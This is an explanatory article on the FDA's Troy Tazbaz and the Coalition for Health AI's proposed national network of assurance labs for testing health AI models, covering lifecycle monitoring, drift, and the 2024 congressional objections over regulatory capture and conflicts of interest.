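# Troy Tazbaz and the debate over independent testing labs for health AI

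## The proposal for a national network of testing labs, 2021 to March 2024

Troy Tazbaz led digital health policy at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from early 2023 until the start of 2025. He directed the Digital Health Center of Excellence, a unit in the FDA's device center that works on medical software, including artificial intelligence (AI). He had spent 11 years at the software company Oracle, where he planned data centers and ended as a senior vice president, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Former Oracle exec Troy Tazbaz tapped as FDA director of digital health*. At the FDA he oversaw new guidance on how companies may change an AI device after it goes on sale and, MedTech Dive reported, draft guidance on what they should show the agency before selling one.

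In December 2023, Tazbaz and eight co-authors proposed a national network of assurance labs, independent bodies not run by the FDA that would test health AI models and report on their performance. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit of health systems, technology companies, startups and patient groups, planned to certify the labs. Tazbaz joined its board as a non-voting federal liaison in March 2024 and left that July. In 2025, CHAI dropped the plan for the labs.

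### What the FDA reviews, and what it doesn't

Software that counts as a medical device, such as a program that looks for tumors in a chest scan, generally needs FDA authorization before its maker can sell it. The agency keeps a public list of the AI devices it has authorized. By September 2026 the list held 1,614 devices, 1,230 of them in radiology, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Nearly all took the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and usually runs no new clinical trial. None of the 1,614 runs on a large language model. The list was a little over half as long when Tazbaz and his co-authors made their proposal, going by Mesko's yearly counts.

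Much hospital software never appears on that list. In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed five kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Updates the Regulatory Definitions of Certain Software Types* (2021) lists them as administrative software, general wellness software, electronic medical records, some programs that only move or display device data, and some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives a clinician recommendations about a patient. The administrative category is wide and, in the statute's wording, which FDA's *Step 2* reproduces, includes billing, appointment schedules, admissions, population health management and "determination of health benefit eligibility". A model that helps decide who gets an appointment or qualifies for a benefit can matter to a patient, but it needs no authorization.

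Decision support software avoids FDA review only if it meets four conditions: it does not analyze medical images or continuous signals, it works with ordinary medical information, it supports a health professional, and it explains its recommendations well enough that the professional need not rely mainly on them. The FDA has also changed its policy since the labs were proposed. Its 2022 guidance treated software that gave a risk score for a specific disease as a device, but the agency relaxed that position in January 2026 (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). It now chooses not to enforce the rules against, for example, a program that estimates future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. A program that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours still needs review.

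A good review before sale is not enough, because a model's accuracy depends on where and when people use it. Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) gives the example of an algorithm that learned from patients in Boston and may not work in Santa Fe, New Mexico. The remedy is local validation, which means testing a model on the patients and in the workflow of the hospital that will use it. A model's performance also changes as patients, data and medical practice change. This is called drift, and catching it takes continuous monitoring, or repeated measurement after the model enters use. Lifecycle management is the broader term for oversight of software from design and data collection through use and monitoring to retirement. The lab plan aimed to do much of this through public-private validation, in which government and private bodies share the testing.

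### CHAI and its blueprint

Sources disagree about when CHAI began. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* dates it to 2021, while Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint* gives December 2022. The earlier date fits better with the recollection of one founder, Brian Anderson, a physician then at MITRE, a nonprofit that advises government agencies. In Healthcare Innovation's interview *MITRE’s Brian Anderson, M.D., Explains Coalition’s AI Blueprint* (2023), he said that he, John Halamka of the Mayo Clinic and Michael Pencina of Duke had got together "about a year and a half ago", which suggests the end of 2021. The later date may mark a more formal start.

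Anderson said the three of them acted because people kept asking them for best practices, and a quick survey found more than 130 published standards with no agreement among them. Duke also had an internal review process for algorithms to share, which it had modeled on the FDA's handling of devices. Pencina recalled in NIH Collaboratory's *Public-Private Partnerships in the Trustworthy Health AI Ecosystem* that he used to joke about playing "mini FDA". As NIH Collaboratory summarized the process, a model goes from development to a silent evaluation, in which it runs but clinicians don't act on it. It is then tested for effectiveness before general use, with further evaluations at regular intervals.

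In April 2023 CHAI published its *Blueprint for Trustworthy AI Implementation Guidance and Assurance for Healthcare*. Academic medical centers, Google, Microsoft and the insurer-owned company Optum took part in the discussions behind it, and the FDA and five other federal bodies attended as observers. Most of its 24 pages describe what trustworthy AI should be: useful, safe, transparent, explainable, fair, secure and protective of privacy. As evidence of problems, it cites a study of 415 published models for reading COVID-19 scans, none of which met its intended purpose.

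The last part of the blueprint covers institutions and contains most of the later plan in rough form. Developers and hospitals would submit tools to an assurance lab, and a public registry modeled on the government's ClinicalTrials.gov would list them. Small and rural hospitals, which can't afford their own data scientists, would get advice. The blueprint also requires a lab to be independent, with no financial or competitive stake in the result of its test, so that it sets minimum standards and does not pick "winners" or "losers". The blueprint does not specify how a lab would prove its independence.

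Anderson traced the idea of outside testers to the White House's AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles that included independent evaluation. He compared the labs to Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark on an electrical appliance shows buyers that someone other than the manufacturer has tested it.

### The JAMA article

The full proposal, *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024), appeared online in the medical journal *JAMA* on December 20, 2023, and in print the next month. Two of its nine authors, Tazbaz and Micky Tripathi, were serving federal officials. Tripathi was the national coordinator for health information technology, whose office sets standards for electronic health records.

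*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* argued that guidance existed but nobody was applying it consistently. Its abstract says there was no public, nationwide way to evaluate health AI objectively and keep assessing its effects in care. Many trials had tested individual models, but each used its own criteria, so a hospital could not compare one product with another. Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2024) quotes the authors as saying that models outside regulation should meet similarly rigorous standards, and as naming early detection of disease, billing, scheduling and public health surveillance. Early detection is an odd item to include because the FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gave a risk score for a specific disease as a device, so on paper the agency already had authority over many such models.

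The labs would offer five levels of evaluation, which Halamka and Cerrato set out in *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* To see how they differ, suppose a company sells a model that predicts which discharged patients will be readmitted within a month, so that nurses can phone them.

The most basic level is technical performance and bias. A lab runs the model on patients whose outcomes it already knows and counts the errors. It would measure the model's sensitivity (the share of returning patients whom the model flags) and specificity (the share of the others whom it does not flag), and check for systematic errors in one direction.

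The lab would next test how the model performs in patient subgroups, because an average can hide a failure. The model might catch 90 of 100 returning patients overall but only 4 of the 10 who live in rural areas. Some groups are too small to judge at all. The blueprint's example is an American Samoan patient, whose group may barely appear in the data. The lab would then need records from elsewhere, which is one argument for having many labs in different places.

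Usability has to be tested with people. In a prospective study, which follows events as they happen, researchers would see whether nurses understand the model's output and can act on it without losing time they need for other work.

An evaluation can also simulate what would follow from deployment, given a hospital's policies and staff. If a model flags 40 patients a day but the nurses can phone only 15, the other 25 flags change nothing, and the model's measured sensitivity overstates its benefit. CHAI argued that the usual accuracy metrics do not fully capture clinical usefulness, and that an evaluation should weigh the costs and benefits of the actions a model prompts. The blueprint had already suggested simulating several days of hospital work before a hospital commits to a tool.

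The remaining level is monitoring after deployment, in which the lab would watch for changes in the input data, the model's predictions, and the way staff use them. Even a new laboratory instrument can make a model less accurate. The blueprint also recommends pooling reports centrally, since a rare failure may look like a one-off at each hospital until reports from many are combined.

The results would go into a public national registry. It was meant to let hospitals compare products before buying, and to let patients look up the models in use at a local hospital and ask a doctor about them. When Healthcare Innovation pressed him, Anderson conceded that ClinicalTrials.gov is not easy to navigate and that CHAI had not "figured out" how to make a registry readable to laypeople.

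Under the proposal, the labs could also help regulators put their guidance into practice. This help would have been informal. Tazbaz acknowledged in an interview that the FDA had no authority to regulate the labs themselves, according to Medtech Insight's *AI Assurance Lab Concept Leaves Potential Regulatory Gap*.

Shah and colleagues considered four other arrangements: local labs, national labs run by the government, commercial labs, and support for developers to test locally. Local labs would suit each hospital's patients best, but Halamka and Cerrato pointed out that smaller systems lack the resources of the big academic centers. They called commercial labs run by large AI developers "not an ideal situation for ethical reasons". The article cited the number and variety of new models and the need for localized testing as reasons against a single national organization.

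Pencina and Anderson both wanted hospitals to validate tools locally, but they later added two arguments against relying on that alone. Pencina drew an analogy to stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. A stent's maker does not hand one to a hospital and tell the hospital to work out whether it is safe. Anderson argued that a hospital that can test only locally has to pay to acquire and configure a tool before it learns whether the tool works. That seems right, though it supports outside testing in general rather than this particular network.

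### The nonprofit and its board

On March 4, 2024, CHAI (2024) announced its launch as a nonprofit, with Anderson as chief executive. Halamka chaired the board, which had seven voting members, four of them from Mayo, Duke, Johns Hopkins and Stanford. The other three were Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz; an investor from the venture firm Bessemer, who also chaired the startup advisory board; and the head of the Digital Medicine Society, a professional nonprofit. Tazbaz and Tripathi held the two non-voting seats.

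Seven of the *JAMA* article's nine authors now sat on the board or, in Anderson's case, ran the organization. So the people who had argued for the labs were now in charge of certifying them, with two federal officials taking part.

CHAI was growing fast, and reports from that week gave membership figures ranging from 1,300 to 1,800 organizations. Anderson said its structure guarded against regulatory capture, in which firms gain control of the rules meant to constrain them, because each seat in a working group carried an equal vote and big technology companies would fill only a handful of the 20 to 40 seats.

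### From submission to report card

The readmission model from the earlier example would have gone to a lab while its developer was still building or selling it. In *Building Trust in Health AI*, CHAI expected submissions from vendors, from hospitals and insurers considering a purchase, and from organizations that had built their own models. The lab would run the model on retrospective data (records of past patients) and score it against a framework common to all the labs. If the model did badly for rural patients, the lab could help the developer fix it.

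After a hospital bought the model, the work would move to the hospital's electronic records system. Anderson told Becker's Hospital Review (*The nonprofit teaming up with Mayo on AI transparency*) that a usability check would cover such things as how the buttons are set up and when alerts appear during a visit. The lab would then use dashboards to track the model for drift. A "report card" in the public registry would include the lab's findings and show where hospitals were using the model. Healthcare Dive reported that a draft template CHAI released in October 2024 had room for a model's intended uses, target patients and maintenance requirements.

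The early steps were much easier to deliver than the late ones. A lab can score a model on old records using only its own computers, but usability tests and monitoring require repeated access to every working hospital that installs the model. When CHAI described its certification program later in 2024, it said it would start with labs that already did pre-deployment testing and certify them against ISO 17025, an international standard for the competence and impartiality of testing laboratories.

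Anderson's early estimate to Becker's was six to twelve labs by the end of the year. By March 8, 2024, in a talk that Healthcare Innovation covered in *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*, he expected about 30 that year, with data diverse enough to represent inner-city Chicago, rural Kansas and the Navajo Nation. Reader (2024) reported that 30 health systems were preparing to set up labs and that Halamka thought major universities would probably host them. The *JAMA* paper had suggested only a small number of labs, which would try out different approaches. Anderson also said in the March talk that the labs had no agreed metrics yet for generative AI, which hospitals were rushing to try.

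## What Tazbaz and the FDA wanted from the labs, 2024

Tazbaz wrote much less about assurance labs than the later argument over them suggests. He co-wrote the *JAMA* proposal, but his own main statement of 2024, a June post on the FDA's website titled *The Promise Artificial Intelligence Holds for Improving Health Care*, mentions the labs in just one line of a list. The post is mainly about quality assurance, which he thought "should be a priority" for health AI. He called for continuous performance monitoring before, during and after deployment, to catch bad data or a weakening model before the model's performance became unsatisfactory. He also wanted quality assurance to suit institutions of every size.

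Tazbaz promised later publications on four topics: standards and tools, quality assurance laboratories, transparency and accountability, and risk management. The one on labs seems never to have appeared. In a follow-up post, *A Lifecycle Management Approach toward Delivering Safe, Effective AI-enabled Health Care*, Tazbaz and John Nicol, a digital health specialist in his unit, wrote about software lifecycles and said they would cover data quality next. Tazbaz's message in FDA's *Digital Health Newsletter* (2024) that August mentions methods, best practices and quality assurance standards, but not labs. He gave no reason, but by then he had left CHAI's board and lawmakers had begun to object, which may have made the labs awkward to discuss.

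Citeline's *Artificial Intelligence* reported that labs should be available by the end of the year as part of the FDA's involvement with CHAI. The agency's medical product centers published a joint paper on AI in March 2024. According to the law firm Covington & Burling, the centers planned demonstration projects on monitoring and a framework for quality assurance.

### The seven phases

Since the 1960s, software engineers have managed programs in stages, from planning to retirement. Tazbaz and Nicol mapped those stages onto AI and got seven phases. MedTech Dive described their diagram as a wheel, because the last phase leads back to the first. The checks in the table below come from the FDA's *The AI Lifecycle expanded to illustrate per-phase considerations*, and the descriptions come from *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices*, a paper the agency wrote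 for its advisers in November 2024.

| Phase | What happens | Examples of what to check |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | The team sets the model's goals, scope and requirements | Problem definition, fairness, choice of metrics |
| Data collection and management | The team gathers and organizes data for training and testing | Suitability, quality, privacy, labeling, sampling bias |
| Model building and tuning | The team develops and refines the model | Results on held-out data, robustness, explainability |
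| Verification and validation | Testers compare accuracy and reliability with the objectives | Error analysis, comparison with other models, deployment tests |
| Model deployment | The model goes into its intended setting | Integration with other systems, reliability, version control |
| Operation and monitoring | Staff keep the product running and fix faults | Alerts, audit logs, drift, incident response |
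| Real-world performance evaluation | Evaluators measure how well the product meets its goals in practice | Comparison with a baseline, errors, user feedback |

Risk management and cybersecurity apply throughout.

Tazbaz and Nicol offered the diagram as a playbook. Their center had reviewed early AI standards and found them general and lacking in detail, so they suggested taking one item at a time and looking for a standard, a metric and a tool to fit it. For the earlier readmission model, "data suitability" would mean checking whether the training records cover enough rural patients and where those records came from. Labs would have needed this work to produce comparable scores, but Tazbaz and Nicol didn't assign any phase to a lab in the post.

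The scheme has outlasted Tazbaz's time at the agency. In April 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), whose AI working group the FDA co-chaired in 2024, circulated a draft titled *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*. It has the same seven phases and adds an eighth, "sunsetting", for taking a product out of use.

### Why Califf wanted help

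Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, argued for outside help more openly than Tazbaz did. On March 5, 2024, the day after CHAI launched as a nonprofit, he told the group that the FDA was considering an assurance lab network and an audit framework. He said the agency was working with public and private partners because "this issue is too large to be contained within the FDA" (*Remarks by FDA Commissioner Robert M. Califf*, 2024).

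With a drug or an ordinary device, the manufacturer monitors the product after sale and the FDA oversees the manufacturer. Califf reasoned, roughly, that because AI applications are numerous and their accuracy drifts, it was unclear who could monitor them all. In his view, to know whether an algorithm improves health, someone has to test it repeatedly and find out what happened to the patients, or at least to a valid sample of them. He thought American health systems could not track outcomes except during a hospital stay, because they lack a shared national way of following patients. For example, if a patient flagged by the readmission model returns to a different hospital, the first hospital's records will show a false alarm.

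Califf had also heard that hospitals were judging AI by whether it improved their finances. The FDA judges a medical product by its effect on health and does not consider cost. He asked CHAI how they would decide together what counted as safe and effective, but didn't offer an answer.

Califf was blunter that October at the HLTH health technology conference. MedCity News' *4 Things That Worry FDA Commissioner Robert Califf* quotes him calling the agency a referee and industry the "first line of defense". He said the FDA would need to be two or three times its size to watch everything. Southwick (2024), in *FDA commissioner talks about AI, drug shortages, and rethinking everything*, reported his view that what happens before an AI product reaches the market is "relatively insignificant" compared with what happens afterward. In another interview, HealthExec's *FDA commissioner urges health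 systems to strengthen AI quality oversight*, Califf compared hospitals to farms, which must follow food safety rules on their own between inspections that may come only every five years.

Califf repeatedly said that he knew of no US health system able to validate AI in the setting where it was used. Taken literally, that is too strong. Axios reported that Sanford Health, a Midwestern system, had its own analysts validate new tools before deployment, although it found that the work took a lot of staff time. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, cites a national sample in which 58.1% of hospitals monitored AI after implementation in 2024. But most of those did not check continuously for drift, and 47.4% of hospitals did not evaluate accuracy after deployment. If Califf meant repeated validation with full follow-up of patients,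 he was probably close to right.

Califf's claim that AI products evolve once they are in use was less well supported. According to the FDA's November 2024 paper, the agency had yet to authorize any "unlocked" AI device, meaning one that keeps learning after release. A locked model always gives the same output for the same input, but it can become less accurate as its inputs change. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and AI specialist, told HealthExec that a new scanner or imaging protocol can reduce accuracy, and that some technical changes may matter more than differences in patients' race or ethnicity. Hospitals therefore need to monitor locked models, mostly because of changes at the hospital rather than in the model. Generative products may fit Califf's description better, since a company that builds on another firm's model may have little control over changes to it.

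### The argument for local monitoring

Califf and Tazbaz made their fullest argument in a second *JAMA* article, *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, written with Haider Warraich, a cardiologist advising the FDA. It appeared online on October 15, 2024, and in print in January 2025. Warraich, Tazbaz and Califf (2025) concluded that recurrent local monitoring after sale should be central to the development of health AI.

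They said a traditional medical product is generally the same wherever a company sells it, so good studies can support its use across the country. But many AI products behave differently in different settings, so one good study isn't enough and someone has to repeat the evaluation. Axendia's *FDA Shares Approach to Regulating AI* (2024) reproduces the passage in which they called this property "contextual sensitivity". They warned that the effort of repeated evaluation "could be beyond any current regulatory scheme", and said industry and others would have to do more of the assessment. RAPS's *FDA officials outline need for oversight of AI in healthcare, biomedicine* also highlights their comparison with an intensive care unit, where equipment monitors a patient continuously.

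The three officials wrote that monitoring could start in fields such as cardiology and oncology, which have strong evidence to guide decisions, or in lower-risk work where staff have time to check the output, according to Knobbe Martens' summary of the article, *FDA Provides Perspective on Goals and Challenges for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. They also called it a "daunting task" to find ways for every developer, including small ones, to keep models safe and effective in diverse settings.

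The setting can matter a lot. Suppose a model that detects a condition has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and two hospitals each run it on 1,000 patients.

At the first hospital, 100 of 1,000 patients (10%) have the condition. The model flags 80 of them, and it also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients. So 80 of its 170 alerts are right, or about 47%.

At the second hospital, only 20 of 1,000 patients (2%) have the condition. The model flags 16 of them and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980, so only 16 of 114 alerts, or about 14%, are right. The model is the same, with the same sensitivity and specificity, but about six in seven alerts at this hospital are false, and many people would start ignoring them.

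The general formula, with prevalence meaning the share of patients who have the condition, is:

correct share of alerts = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

A hospital that knows its own prevalence can account for it without a local test by putting it into the formula along with a lab's published figures. But sensitivity and specificity can change too. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a review article, lists new scanners, altered workflows and different prevalence as changes that may call for revalidation. If specificity at the second hospital turned out to be 80%, the model would wrongly flag 196 healthy patients, and only about 8% of its alerts would be right. Nobody could learn that from the first hospital's data. The IMDRF draft also lists the risk of misaligned performance when a product's context of use differs from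 the one in its validation.

### How much of this a central lab could do

Labs are well suited to the verification and validation phase, and their published figures would also give hospitals a baseline. A hospital that measures a model's specificity at 80% can't tell whether something has gone wrong unless it knows that the figure was 90% elsewhere.

The last three phases are harder to centralize. CHAI wanted its labs to use dashboards to monitor models in use, and a lab could do the statistics. But the hospital would still have to supply the outcomes, which Califf said health systems didn't have once a patient went home. The hospital would also have to keep track of when it replaced a scanner, decide how many false alerts its nurses could tolerate, and switch the model off if it performed badly enough. The FDA hadn't worked this out either, and in its November 2024 paper it asked its advisers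 which strategies and tools could keep a generative device consistent across many sites and deal with regional biases.

So the labs would have been best at the stage that Califf considered less important. They could still have been worthwhile, since testing a model once in a lab is cheaper than having hundreds of hospitals each discover that it never worked. But they would not have met the FDA's main aim unless hospitals also developed ways to measure their own results, and the labs could have done only some of that work for them.

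### The FDA had no authority over the labs

Tazbaz made his remark about the FDA's lack of authority over the labs in an interview with the Pink Sheet, a trade publication that covers drug regulation. According to a summary in its sister title, Medtech Insight, developers would use the labs to check that their models worked correctly before submitting them to the FDA. The agency could have judged a device and its supporting evidence, but would have had no control over how the lab ran its business.

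The FDA relies on outside bodies elsewhere. Section 523 of the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act authorizes third-party review of 510(k) applications. A company sends its application to a private organization that the FDA has recognized. The organization reviews it and recommends a decision, but the FDA makes the final one, as the agency's *510(k) Third Party Review Program* explains. The FDA's deadline is 30 calendar days, according to C&M Health Law's *FDA Releases Final Guidance on 510(k) Third Party Review Program* (2025). The program covers low- to moderate-risk devices and frees FDA scientists for more complex ones. If the outside review is poor, the agency may have to redo all or part of it.

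Section 514(d) covers testing laboratories. Under the Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment, which became permanent in September 2023, the FDA accredits labs that test devices, and manufacturers can use those labs' summary reports in their applications. FDA's *Testing Laboratories* requires the labs to meet the program's specifications and ISO 17025, which CHAI also chose for its own certification.

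The big difference is that the FDA can withdraw accreditation from an accredited lab that does bad work. In September 2025 it announced that it had done so after audits found that some labs did not meet the requirements. In some cases it had concerns about the integrity of the data, according to FDA's *Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA)*, and it stopped accepting those labs' reports. The FDA could not have done this to an assurance lab. CHAI would have had to catch the problem and act on it, even if the lab belonged to one of its own members.

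The proposal gave the labs no power to authorize a device, and a good report from one would not have bound the FDA. This also complicates the charge, which lawmakers soon made, that the agency was outsourcing its job. But the FDA was lending its name to testers it could neither inspect nor discipline, which is a reasonable concern.

The FDA had firmer power over manufacturers. According to the November 2024 paper, the agency may require monitoring after sale as a condition for certain AI devices, and in 2025 its draft guidance asked manufacturers for monitoring plans. Tazbaz told AdvaMed, the device industry's trade association, in its *Medtech POV* that any AI legislation would have to address how models perform after deployment. The FDA's existing powers over device makers did not cover the software that Congress had removed from the definition of a device.

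## Objections from Congress and industry, May 2024 to January 2025

Startups and their investors began to object within a week of CHAI's launch as a nonprofit. Reader reported on March 11, 2024, that they had played no part in planning the labs and feared that whoever ran the labs would gain an unfair advantage. By May, Republican members of Congress had taken up the complaint, and they pursued it for the rest of the year.

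### The May hearing

On May 22, 2024, the health subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee questioned the directors of the FDA's drug, biologics and device centers, according to the committee Democrats' *Check Up* (2024). Jeff Shuren, whose device center included Tazbaz's unit, told the members that the number of AI products was about to "skyrocket" and that the agency would never have the resources to review them all. He said the existing framework suited hardware but not generative AI. He wanted a system of third-party certification, which "would require help from Congress".

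Mariannette Miller-Meeks, a physician and Republican from Iowa, asked whether the FDA would outsource certification to CHAI. Fox reported in *House Health Subcommittee grills FDA leaders over med device missteps* that she pointed out that Google and Microsoft were founding members and that the Mayo Clinic, which she said had more than 200 AI deployments, employed some of CHAI's leaders. "It does not pass the smell test," she said, adding that she saw "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture".

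Shuren answered that his center dealt with CHAI as a federal liaison, as it did with other AI coalitions, and did not involve it in reviewing applications. "They don't work for us, and we don't work for them," he said. He conceded part of her point about membership, since he had told CHAI it needed more people from the medical technology industry. But his answer covered only the present and left open who would do the certifying if Congress gave him the system he was asking for.

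### The June letter and the July resignations

On June 18, Republican lawmakers wrote to the FDA that its partnership with CHAI would create a "clear conflict of interest" in setting standards for AI. Aguilar (2024), in *Lawmakers blast FDA for relationship to AI advocacy group*, reported that the lawmakers objected to technology companies such as Microsoft and Google and to large health systems that incubate AI businesses. They asked what role the FDA would have in the labs and how the labs' work would differ from the agency's own authority to approve devices. They said they supported the FDA's objectives but cautioned against "outsourcing FDA equities" (the agency's responsibilities) to groups that did not guarantee small businesses a place in their governance.

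The FDA at first defended the arrangement. In late June it told Fierce Healthcare that working with industry groups was regular practice, and the agency's website listed six such partnerships in digital health. About two weeks later, Tazbaz and Tripathi were no longer on the board.

The two officials left for different stated reasons. Tripathi had become acting chief AI officer of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, and co-chair of its AI task force. He said these roles involved work across all HHS agencies and could present conflicts, and that his withdrawal was "not a reflection at all on CHAI". For Tazbaz, the FDA said only that there was "no longer a need to engage at that level in the organization". Coalition for Health AI's *Predictive AI Newsletter* (2024) said that both men had resigned to avoid potential conflicts with HHS's work on AI.

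Tripathi's reason is plausible on its own. The FDA's is weak because it doesn't explain what had changed since March, when Califf publicly welcomed the group and Tazbaz took his seat. Nobody involved said the lawmakers' letter was the cause, though the timing makes it hard to rule out.

The resignations had less practical effect than the headlines suggested. Staff from both agencies kept contributing to CHAI's working groups. Ravindranath (2024) reported in *Startups approach post-pandemic stability* that CHAI also appeared to shelve a planned advisory board of government officials, which its leaders called unrelated to the resignations. They said they would focus on building the lab network.

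The resignations did not satisfy the critics either. Joe Grogan, who had directed domestic policy in Trump's first White House, and Naomi Lopez, a health policy consultant, ran the AI Healthcare Working Group. In a July 15 comment to the Justice Department's antitrust division, Grogan and Lopez (2024) welcomed the resignations but said the officials "should never have been involved to begin with". They asked the department to scrutinize how the labs would be set up, governed and used.

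### Palm's announcement and the second letter

That September, at the Health Datapalooza conference in Washington, deputy health secretary Andrea Palm announced that the administration would launch a national network of assurance labs. CHAI's chief executive, Anderson, told Fierce Healthcare at the time that he did not know what the announcement meant. Either HHS was planning its own network or it was endorsing CHAI's without telling him. Tripathi also endorsed the idea of the labs at a public event that month, although he had left CHAI's board to avoid conflicts.

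In a July reorganization, HHS had put Tripathi's office in charge of AI policy and strategy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2024). The office already ran a voluntary certification program for electronic health records. These roles made it a plausible home for a federal lab program, and the next letter went to Tripathi rather than the FDA.

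Four Republicans signed the letter: Dan Crenshaw of Texas, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, Jay Obernolte of California and Miller-Meeks. Politico reported it on December 2, about a month after Trump won the presidential election. The four asked HHS to walk back its support for CHAI's model. They said the labs would lead to regulatory capture and stifle innovation, and they were "particularly troubled" by the prospect of fee-based labs made up of companies that compete, as Fox reported in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*. They also questioned what legal authority Tripathi's office had to create labs that would supplement FDA review, and warned that overlapping duties among agencies would confuse the companies they regulate. They asked eleven questions and requested answers by December 20. Tripathi's office told Fox that it could not comment at that time.

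By then, news coverage was unclear about who would run the labs. *Proposal for AI regulation in healthcare draws Republican criticism*, in Becker's Hospital Review, described the lawmakers as opposed to "government-run labs", and Fox wrote of "government-administered" testing. CHAI had proposed private labs with private certification, and the lawmakers' phrase about competing companies only makes sense for private labs. Palm's announcement probably added to the confusion.

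The critics made three separate complaints, which they often conflated as regulatory capture. A lab could be biased toward its owner's products, established companies could use the system to keep newcomers out, and a private group could gain a regulator's power without its accountability. A rule that fixes one problem can leave the others unsolved or make them worse.

### Labs that belong to AI developers

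Julie Yoo, a general partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, described the conflict of interest to Reader. She said several of the organizations that would review AI ran their own AI incubators, so they could end up judging direct competitors of their own products. Halamka, CHAI's chairman, had said at a conference in March 2024 that Mayo already had an assurance lab, which tested both commercial products and algorithms Mayo had developed itself.

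A lab could count honestly and still publish a comparison that favors its owner. Suppose a university has built a readmission model from its own patients' records, and its lab tests that model against a startup's. Among 100 of the university's patients who returned within a month, the university's model catches 85 and the startup's catches 75. At a hospital where neither model was trained, both might catch 78 of 100. The lab would also get a close look at a competitor's product, and Fierce Healthcare noted that intellectual property was a particular worry if academic medical centers were to host the labs.

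If developers pay for their own tests, a lab that fails too many models may lose customers to a more lenient one. Anderson wanted a competitive market of labs to hold down prices, according to Faces of Digital Health's *How will health AI assurance labs look like and who will pay* (2024). Competition probably would do that, but it would also let developers look for a lenient lab. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities paid for the ratings.

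CHAI's answer was its certification program, which would certify labs against ISO 17025. CHAI said the standard "helps to ensure" that labs are competent and free of commercial conflicts of interest. Labs would have to follow FDA guidance on real-world data when assembling test sets, and the results would be public. Anderson said in December 2024 that labs must have no conflicts of interest with AI vendors.

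Shared standards and public results would have made a lenient lab easier to spot, because its scores would look odd beside those of other labs. But ISO 17025 doesn't prohibit a company from testing its products in a lab it owns. It requires the lab to identify risks to its impartiality and show how it removes or reduces them. CHAI relied on the standard for this in *Building Trust in Health AI*, its public outline of the program, and described no separate procedure for disclosing conflicts of interest. When about 80 people from member organizations met in Las Vegas in October 2024 to discuss the labs, they were still working out how labs would disclose conflicts of interest, among other questions.

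CHAI's funding and board also made its position as certifier awkward. Founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million to it, according to an agreement that Fierce Healthcare obtained. It is unclear from Fierce Healthcare's report whether that was the total or each system's share. Employees of those four systems also held most of the votes on CHAI's board. If universities hosted the labs, CHAI might well have had to decide whether labs at its own funders were impartial.

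This problem was hard to solve because a lab needs large numbers of patient records with known outcomes, and the institutions that have them are mostly big health systems, many of which also develop AI. If CHAI had taken Anderson's rule literally, it would have excluded many of its likeliest hosts. A softer rule could have barred a lab from testing any product that competed with its owner's. That would be workable with 30 labs, but much less so with the two that Anderson was promising by the end of 2024, since barring one would leave a developer with only the other. The critics were mostly right about this flaw in the plan, though better rules and more labs could have reduced it.

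### Who could enter the market

No law would have required developers to use an assurance lab, but critics worried that hospitals would. If enough hospitals refused to buy a model without a report card, developers would need one to enter the market, and whoever wrote the tests would set the requirements. The tests might suit the products that large companies already sold. Even a fair test costs a startup a larger share of its budget than it costs Microsoft.

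Punit Soni, founder of Suki AI, which sells software to reduce doctors' administrative work, thought it significant that CHAI's partners were all large academic and technology organizations. He warned that working only with such organizations raised the risk of capture and would hinder innovation later. According to Fierce Healthcare, Andreessen Horowitz similarly argued that CHAI's leadership would give big technology companies more control over market entry.

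Andreessen Horowitz had earlier been friendlier to CHAI. In July 2023, five months before the *JAMA* proposal, *Washington* (Rom, Clark and colleagues, 2023), an essay on the firm's website, praised CHAI's work with regulators on bias and the idea of a nutrition-style label for clinical software. It also proposed a new FDA pathway, in which the agency would approve a general-purpose model once and then review the smaller, specialized ones less strictly, with surveillance after sale. So the firm accepted some oversight, at least in print, but preferred a lighter federal review. It also invests in health AI startups, which would have had to submit their products to the labs. Like Mayo, it therefore had a stake in the outcome, though that doesn't make Yoo's argument wrong.

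Pencina, the Duke scientist who had helped found CHAI, told Fierce Healthcare that the lawmakers' claim about small businesses was false. He said that large technology companies had one of the board's seven votes, and that the membership was one-third academic, one-third commercial, and one-third nonprofit health systems and advocacy groups, with "hundreds of startup members". Anderson told Reader that small firms that wanted a say in the standards should join, and that CHAI would be a failure if only universities and big technology companies led it.

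Pencina's count of the votes was correct. In the board list that CHAI published in March 2024, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz was the only voting member from a large technology company. Google had no vote, although its executives co-chaired two of the advisory boards, including the one for patients and communities. But the big academic health systems held the majority and were incumbents too, so the count doesn't resolve the complaint about incumbents. A venture investor and Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins, who had founded an AI company, gave startups some representation on the board. Hundreds of startup members could join working groups but did not control those board seats.

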